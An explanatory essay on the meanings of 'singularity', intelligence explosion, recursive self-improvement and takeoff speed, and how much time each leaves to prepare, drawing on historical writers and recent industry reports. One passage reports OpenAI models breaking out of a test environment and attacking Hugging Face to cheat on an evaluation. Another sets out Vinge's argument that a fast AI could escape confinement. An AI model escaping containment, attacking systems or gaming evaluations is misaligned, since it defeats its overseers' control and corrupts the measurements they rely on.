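# The singularity in AI forecasting, and how much time it would leave to prepare

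## The basic ideas behind the question

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, "the singularity" has three main meanings. Some writers mean that technological change keeps accelerating. Others mean that nobody today can predict what minds smarter than ours will do once they exist. Still others mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes years of progress in months or less. The discussion forum LessWrong distinguishes the same three meanings. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone may expect computing to get cheaper at an increasing rate but doubt that machines will ever design their own successors.

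Most of the worry about having too little time to prepare is about the intelligence explosion. Laws, safety tests and international agreements take months or years to put in place. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that, measures begun when the change started would not be ready until it was over. Whether this could happen depends on how AI research works and how much of it AI can do.

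### How AI research works

Building a leading AI model takes two broad kinds of work, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and watch over training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In practice, the work runs in a cycle. Someone proposes a change, such as reordering the training data, and someone codes it. The team trains one small model with the change and one without, and if the change helps, tries it at a larger scale. Changes that pass these tests go into the next big training run, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Experiments and training both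 use computing power, or compute, which companies also need to run their AI systems.

AI can help with each part, though unevenly. It has progressed furthest with code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. An AI agent (a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) can also run experiments all night, repeatedly changing a program, running it and timing it, and many copies can do so at once. AI has been less help with ideas. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue, although an AI that only ranked other people's ideas well would prevent many wasted experiments. To help with compute, AI can find software that gets more out of the chips a company already owns. It can also help design better chips, but a factory still has to make them.

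The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the project runs about five times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude produced more of it.

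### A loop that feeds itself

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The word "self" is slightly misleading, since a model usually helps build a later one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, describes three routes for the loop. AI can write better code and designs, produce better training data, and work in groups of agents that divide the labour and specialise.

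Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even when humans still do almost everything, so by his definition the loop is already running. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor without human help, and says that it has not reached that point. Ord's broader definition is more useful here because it lets us ask how strong the loop is, not just whether it exists.

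One measure of that strength is AI-attributable acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because researchers use AI, compared with the earlier pace. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this acceleration at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the company's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Attributing 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 to AI would give an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7. This estimate is uncertain because METR called the 80 per cent figure uncertain, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

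An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that years of AI progress happen in months or less. A feedback loop does not guarantee an explosion. Better chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips, which has led to fast progress but no explosion. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that anyone who expects a feedback loop to explode needs to explain why it would not peter out.

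Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software feedback loop, the part that runs on better algorithms and training methods alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. This loop can turn quickly. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware waits on years of manufacturing and construction. Several things could still slow it down:

- Easy discoveries run out.
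- Experiments need compute, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps take a long time however clever the researcher is, above all the big training runs.

The returns to research effort, written *r*, measure the first of these obstacles. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency. At *r* = 0.5, effort must quadruple for efficiency to double. Suppose that AI does all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency can come sooner than the last, provided that nothing else gets in the way, while if *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually because computation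 has physical limits, but how far software could improve before then is unknown.

### Three kinds of growth

Steady growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. When growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1.

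| Months elapsed | Steady: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every 12 months | Faster than exponential: doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5… months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

Readings taken only at the start and at month 12 would not be enough to tell the columns apart. The gap is clear by month 21, three months before the fastest curve ends.

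Those three months come from a sum. The total of 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never passes 24, because each new term covers half of the distance that remains. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 24 months, with the tenth lasting about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. The curve exceeds every finite number before the 24 months end, and that end date is called a mathematical singularity. Ord credits Ray Solomonoff with an early version of this idea from 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and the whole series takes four.

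No physical process reaches a singularity. Ord explains why in terms of the "generation time", which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. A singularity requires infinitely many trips in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. But a real trip seems bound to have a minimum length, since models take time to train and experiments take time to run. Chan and colleagues add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and that hardware speed is limited. The chips, the data or the general approach to building AI may also cap progress well below any limit on intelligence itself.

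Growth can be alarming even without a singularity. Suppose that each trip round the loop doubles capability and takes at least a month. The doublings get shorter, as in the table, until they reach that minimum. After that, growth is an ordinary exponential, doubling capability every month and multiplying it by about 4,000 in a year. In a simpler example from Ord, AI makes research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and each year still brings a decade of progress.

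A quantity can grow faster than exponentially without having a singularity, a date at which it becomes infinite. If it grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after, and the pattern continues, it will eventually exceed any exponential, but Ord shows that it stays finite at every date. One simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) does "generate a singularity", within six years. That result gives a date by which the equations must have stopped describing the world, not a date when anything actually becomes infinite.

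### The date and the speed

A timeline is a forecast of when a particular AI capability will arrive, and forecasters choose different capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several answers to the question "time until what?" One is the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that can do every part of AI research and so replace the people who do it, even if it cannot yet do other jobs. Others are AI that could automate all white-collar work, some impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people can therefore give dates years apart even if they expect the same course of events.

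Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two ways of measuring its speed, by duration and by economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would feel like upheaval to anyone living through it. At 30 per cent a year, the threshold many writers use for explosive growth, world output would double in about 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

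AI could also improve rapidly while the economy changes little. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in what AI systems can do (a capabilities takeoff) from a takeoff in their effect on the world (an impact takeoff). If capabilities ran far ahead of impact, the public would see little of the progress until companies decided to release their systems.

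The speed of takeoff is a separate question from its date. Ajeya Cotra shows this in *Not all short timelines are created equal* by holding the date fixed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers across the physical technologies, then describes what different people expect next. Some expect vastly superhuman AI within months, and soon afterwards technology that would have taken humans centuries. Others think the feedback loop of AI helping to build better AI must wait until machines also automate the physical side of making AI, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only somewhat faster research, or research that keeps its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed.

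The date when AI matches human researchers doesn't determine how quickly it then surpasses them. AI might match them only in 2045 and be far ahead by the end of that year, which would be a fast takeoff. Or it might match them in 2028 and take until 2045 to get far ahead, which would be a slow one. The date and the speed may still be linked, making some combinations more likely than others. Cotra thinks that a slower takeoff probably goes with later dates, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise expects a slower takeoff if AI research is fully automated only in 2045. But a slower takeoff can also favor an earlier date, because AI that gives researchers growing help before it matches them brings that date forward.

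The combination of timing and speed matters a good deal for preparation. The late, fast case leaves almost two decades for work that can begin now, such as drafting laws or training inspectors, but only months for work that needs the powerful system, such as testing it. The early, slow case roughly reverses those proportions.

### How long a preparation window is

The preparation window for a protective measure is the time left before that measure would come too late to work. The measure's response time is the time from the decision to act until the measure is in force and working. The measure arrives in time only if its response time is no longer than the window.

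Suppose a measure, such as a new inspection agency with trained staff, has a response time of 36 months. Suppose also that a clear warning sign appears 12 months before strong self-improvement begins, that the rapid phase then lasts 6 months, and that the agency must be working by the end of that phase to be of any use. The window on the day of the sign is 12 + 6 = 18 months, so work on the agency must start 36 − 18 = 18 months before the sign. A government that waits for the sign will open its agency 18 months after the rapid phase ends. To be on time, it must act on a forecast, before any sign has appeared and without knowing whether one ever will. Real events would also be harder to date than those in this example because, as Mowshowitz says, self-improvement has no single starting moment.

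The length of "the window" varies, even for one fixed course of events. If the agency had to be working before the rapid phase began, its window on the day of the sign would be 12 months, but work would have to start 24 months before the sign. A company rule that takes 3 months to bring in could meet the same deadline even if the company decided on it 9 months after the sign.

Some windows for preparation recur with each new model. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which each model arrives sooner than the last and leaves less time to check it before it helps build the next one. If the gaps between models were 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a two-month safety test would fit into the first three gaps but not the fourth.

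AI may also shorten response times, though it will help some measures more than others. Chan and colleagues compare computer security with vaccines. Attack and defence in computer security are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both, although the organisations that have to act on the defences may lag behind. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient, and designing the vaccine faster does little to speed up those steps.

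## How the word "singularity" has been used since 1958

The three meanings of "singularity" came into use at different times, and the oldest had nothing to do with AI. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put it into print in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

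Ulam's recollection is a single sentence. He named no cause except technology in general and gave no date or advice. He did not say which of the two men chose the word, although later writers credit von Neumann with it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. A curve cannot continue smoothly through such a point, which suits a claim about the limits of forecasting, but Ulam may have used the phrase loosely.

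Von Neumann's 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, had already discussed the dangers. He argued that industry had grown safely since the eighteenth century because it could always spread over more territory, and that by his own time that room had run out. He did not think governments could escape the danger by suppressing harmful technologies one at a time. Technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would work, he explains in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotes. His record as a forecaster was mixed. Ulam remembered most of his guesses about the approach of the Second World War as "amazingly correct", but von Neumann also thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the war, and it did not come.

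The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, but he did not call it a singularity. Vernor Vinge quotes the key passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design better machines than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that condition was all he wrote about preparing.

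### Vinge and the limit to prediction

Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of minds smarter than ours. He first used it on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* comes from his short article in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

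Vinge knew Ulam's sentence, and in a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, he explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. Both expected a situation that people could not know in advance, but von Neumann traced it to technological progress in general, while Vinge traced it to one product of that progress, something smarter than a human. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, they will soon make smarter ones, and things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

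In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge added causes, a date and some thoughts on preparing. Superhuman intelligence might come from a computer that "wakes up", from a large network and its users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended on better hardware, so he based his date on the steady improvement of computers. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, he committed himself to a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away.

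Vinge's forecast depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop, most participants agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than the majority assumed, which would make the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge wrote that if the minority were right, there might never be a singularity, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of better machines. His forecast is easier to check than Good's because he described what would happen if it failed.

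Vinge expected the event to leave almost no time to prepare. He thought it would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off, and that the human era could be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He expected slower symptoms beforehand, as machines took over more and more skilled jobs and radical ideas became commonplace sooner. In another version of the essay, *The Singularity* (1993), he guessed that new ideas now took about eighteen months to reach the wider culture, down from decades, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

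He doubted that anyone could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also rejected two ways to make the result safe:

- Confinement would fail because of speed. A mind that ran a million times faster than its jailers would live through almost two years in one of their minutes, and would have plenty of time to think of a way out.
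- Built-in rules would fail because of competition. Any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival.

Vinge thought people would still have the freedom to "establish initial conditions", which he compared to starting an avalanche, but he was unsure which nudge would be right. He had hoped to find that improving human intelligence was a clearly safer path, but he could not show that it was.

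Vinge's case against prevention does not depend on speed. It would apply equally to a technology that took fifty years to mature, and it would fail if all the serious competitors accepted the same limits and could check that the others were keeping to them. He was also less sure of the event than his tone suggests. He wrote that the singularity would happen *if* it could, and Vinge's own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

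Other science-fiction writers soon gave the word their own meanings. In 1989, Marc Stiegler used it for a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed by trying to keep up. His version is the closest to the question of time to prepare, because it depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on how quickly technology changes. A 1996 novel by Ken MacLeod includes a promise that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire.

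### Kurzweil and the smooth curve

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029, and that progress would then accelerate until humans and computers essentially merged around 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He attributes the singularity to the acceleration of technology as a whole, and bases the dates on long-running trends that he extends into the future.

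Those dates are sixteen years apart, compared with Vinge's month or two. A government that trusted Kurzweil's curves could wait until AI matched humans and still have time to pass laws and train inspectors, provided those measures were needed only by 2045.

Journalists often attach other meanings to Kurzweil's forecast. In 2011 the *New Yorker*, also quoted in the dictionary, described his singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, but Kurzweil dates that event to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is close to Vinge's meaning but fits badly with the smooth curves Kurzweil uses to derive his dates.

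### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely |
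| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a mind requires being as smart as it is |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology could produce minds smarter than ours, those minds could improve themselves, and the result could be very strange.

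The strong claims conflict. Suppose someone who expects AI to surpass humans well before 2099 forecasts computing in that year by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to the event-horizon school, the forecast is worthless because nobody can outguess a superhuman mind. According to the intelligence-explosion school, it is too low, because progress would outpace Moore's law once it ran at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons. Those two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human AI, nobody can predict that the AI will quickly improve itself.

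The strong event-horizon claim is the easiest of the three to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they played as well as it does. But a beginner who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people may have useful evidence about how quickly a superhuman AI could arrive even if they cannot predict what it would do.

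Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers others, as one splitting atom can split more, and the outcome depends on how many each triggers on average. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others of similar size, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, there are about 117 in the fiftieth round, and the number keeps growing. The average does not determine how long each round lasts. Fifty rounds would take about a year if each lasted a week, but half a century if each lasted a year, so an average above one does not establish that there would be little time to prepare.

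Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning of the word and lists Vinge as its advocate, but Vinge's 1993 essay contains support for all three schools. Vinge based his predicted date on a steady trend in hardware, as the accelerating-change school does. He also described the "essence" of the singularity in two ways, as superhuman intelligence and as the "intellectual runaway" that follows from it. This mixture helps to explain why later readers conflated the three schools.

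### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

Yudkowsky complained about the result, which he called "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by people who had picked up the word from a newspaper and concluded that the singularity was a religion for computer enthusiasts. A 1994 piece in *Science Fiction Eye* had already mocked excited talk about the singularity as the symptom of an illness. In 2013 the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had helped found, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

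The replacement terms were also more precise. "Intelligence explosion" refers to one of the three claims. Researchers can state the speed of a "takeoff" in months and ask how strong "recursive self-improvement" is. "The singularity" suggests a single moment, and in mathematics the word often means a point where a value becomes infinite.

People still use the word "singularity" where it has a mathematical meaning. Forecasters speak of a "software-only singularity" when the software feedback loop keeps accelerating, and economists speak of an "economic singularity" when the growth of output accelerates in a similar way. They can write down the equation that produces the acceleration and test whether its assumptions hold, which nobody could do with Ulam's sentence.

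### Altman and the claim that it has begun

The general use of the word came back into the news in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He gives AI's help with AI research as the main cause of the takeoff and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He adds two slower loops, in which the money that AI earns pays for more data centres and robots may eventually build more robots. He wrote that AI agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that find new insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might come in 2027.

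Altman expects people to find the process "impressive but manageable". He says the singularity "happens bit by bit", because each new ability astonishes people and then becomes routine. He also says exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential curves do look this way from every point, so no date on one is special, and the curve contains no mathematical singularity. Elsewhere in the essay, Altman imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. This is harder to reconcile with gradual change, because research that suddenly ran 10 or 120 times as fast would break away from the smooth curve.

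Under Altman's plan, developers first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and society adapts by learning from its mistakes. Altman wants people to start discussing the limits on its use as soon as possible. The plan works only if developers solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and he doesn't estimate how long either will take.

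Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that people on social media hotly debated whether AI had begun to improve itself. Among the critics, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that a calm start is not evidence that the rest will be calm, because the world would look strange only once superintelligence existed, not when it was close. He also rejects Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. People adapted to earlier tools by finding new work, but an AI that was better at everything would do the new work too. He gives the example of chess, where a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone for a brief period, until the human no longer added anything.

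Mowshowitz expects the singularity to happen quickly, but he gives little evidence in that essay for a sudden change. He makes a stronger case that slow change would not be enough, because extra years help only if people can still respond at the end of them.

By July 2026 Altman was blunter, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote much the same on X. Their remarks appeared soon after news that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, a sceptic, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

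Jackson's test is independence from human control, which is not the core claim of any of Yudkowsky's schools. An AI could make research a hundred times faster while remaining obedient, or escape without speeding it up. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about how well OpenAI contained its models, but evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun would have to come from the pace of AI research. Altman's gradual version is even harder to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could treat every new capability as another sign of it.

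### Google and "recursive self-improvement"

Newer terms, such as recursive self-improvement (RSI), can vary just as much in meaning. In October 2026 Google released a round-table discussion about its Gemini 4 Argon model, in which co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and that its researchers and the model now "work hand in hand to make the next version", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Later that month Pichai, Google's chief executive, seemed to disagree. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes him as saying, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI."

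The two statements are compatible. Brin used the term broadly, as Ord does, for a loop in which people and AI share the work. Pichai meant the end of the process, which is closer to Anthropic's narrow sense. In the same interview, Pichai also described "RSI loops along with AI researchers" in parts of Google's work, much as Brin had.

Neither man gave a measurement of how much faster AI had made the research. In its safety report on Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). That finding is not strong evidence either, since it relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. At the end of November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless credited recursive self-improvement with the faster pace of its models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are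 improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google's parent company was also spending about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, so the faster pace alone cannot show how much AI contributed.

The definition matters more once legislators use the term. In September 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to the same Russian report. Under Ord's definition, the law could cover the coding agents that Google and Anthropic already use in their research. If the law used Anthropic's definition instead, it would cover nothing that Anthropic says it has built so far. It would apply only once an AI could develop its successor alone, and by then there might be little time left to enforce it.

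### Smith's local singularities, and a table of senses

The economist Noah Smith still uses the older word in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in two senses. "The Singularity" is Vinge's event, in which AI crosses some threshold of ability and becomes godlike almost at once. Smith also writes of "little local Singularities", in which a technology becomes useful enough for firms to adopt, raises productivity very quickly in one part of the economy, and then has little more to add. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and in machines with built-in computing.

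A local singularity doesn't require AI that improves itself. Steady progress in AI could cause one local singularity after another as AI became good enough for each kind of work. People in a particular industry could therefore have very little time to adjust even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

The table lists the senses writers have given the word, the evidence that would confirm each one, and what each implies about the time left to prepare.

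| Sense | What would confirm it | Does it imply a short window? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ulam's recollection, Kurzweil) | Many technologies keep improving at a rising pace, and forecasts from long trends come true on time | No. If the curves hold, people can see the dates coming years ahead |
| Overwhelming change (Stiegler) | Laws, training and safety measures increasingly arrive too late to work | Yes, by definition |
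| Limit to prediction (Vinge in 1983) | AI surpasses humans in general, and methods of forecasting that used to work then fail | It implies nothing about length, but favours preparing before the event |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky, Vinge in 1993) | AI's own contribution makes research so fast that years of progress take months | Yes, for measures that people begin after it starts or that need the new systems |
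| Software-only singularity | AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips | Yes, and new chip factories would not slow it down |
| Economic singularity | The growth rate of world output keeps rising, far beyond anything on record | Not necessarily. Fast growth could come long after the AI that causes it |
| Gradual singularity (Altman) | Capabilities become superhuman along a smooth curve while people keep up | No, though Mowshowitz doubts that slow change would make adaptation possible |
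| Independence from human control (Jackson) | AI sets its own goals, sustains itself and resists attempts to shut it down | It sets a deadline for containment measures, but not a date |
| Local singularity (Smith) | Productivity in one part of the economy jumps within a few years and then levels off | Yes, but only for the people and rules in that part of the economy |

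## Philosophical arguments that self-improvement would be fast, and the objections

The intelligence explosion began as an argument about what a clever enough machine could do, decades before anyone had data on AI helping with AI research. Good wanted such a machine soon. He opened his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. His case that an explosion would follow has four steps:

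1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Step 3 follows from the definition. The first machine can design better machines than people can, so if people built it, it can design one better than itself. Step 4 needs a further assumption, because the designer is now a machine and the definition compares machines only with people. For the chain to continue, each smarter machine must also be a better designer than the machine that built it, by enough that the gains don't dwindle. Good took this for granted, and he didn't say how long each step would take.

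Good also compared his machine with a single person, "however clever", although large teams design real computers. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might still be worse at design than an engineering company. Running many copies of the machine would largely solve this problem, if there were enough chips. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher threshold, defining an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole.

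### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

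1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. Examples include a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect to have decades to negotiate a treaty.

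He supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

Premise 2 requires that people build the AI with a method they can easily extend to get something smarter. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, is easier to extend, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent of premise 2 would have to claim that humans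 are already near a peak of intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop at our own level, and Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

In premise 3, Chalmers supplies the assumption missing from Good's fourth step, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this a proportionality thesis. Suppose each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, AI would be over 100 times as intelligent as at the start, and 100 times human intelligence is one of the thresholds Chalmers suggests for AI++. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, each machine still builds a better one, but intelligence never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it began.

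The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude shrinking steps, because each new system must beat its creator by at least a fixed amount. This addresses the logic of the argument but doesn't show that real systems would meet the definition. Chalmers agreed that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

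Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis is weak. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in design ability separated a computer from "nothing of importance". This is a single example, and Turing had colleagues and a century of mathematics to draw on. Chalmers also reports a parody of the argument that a teacher suggested to him. It supposes a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including the teaching of teachers. The superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't turn out pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains have limits. Designing AI may well be different, but showing that would require evidence from AI research.

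Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom put the dwindling or growing gains into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, it is:

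Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply the optimization power. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than they do.

Past the crossover, a smarter system supplies more optimization power, so the pace of improvement depends on recalcitrance. The table shows the simplest case, in which the AI does all the work and optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year.

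| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance… | Intelligence after 6 months | After 11 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 2 | 12 | no finite value |
| stays the same | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| doubles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| quadruples | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The AI improves itself without human help in all four rows, but only the first resembles Good's explosion. In the last two, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The formula shows where people disagree but not which row is right.

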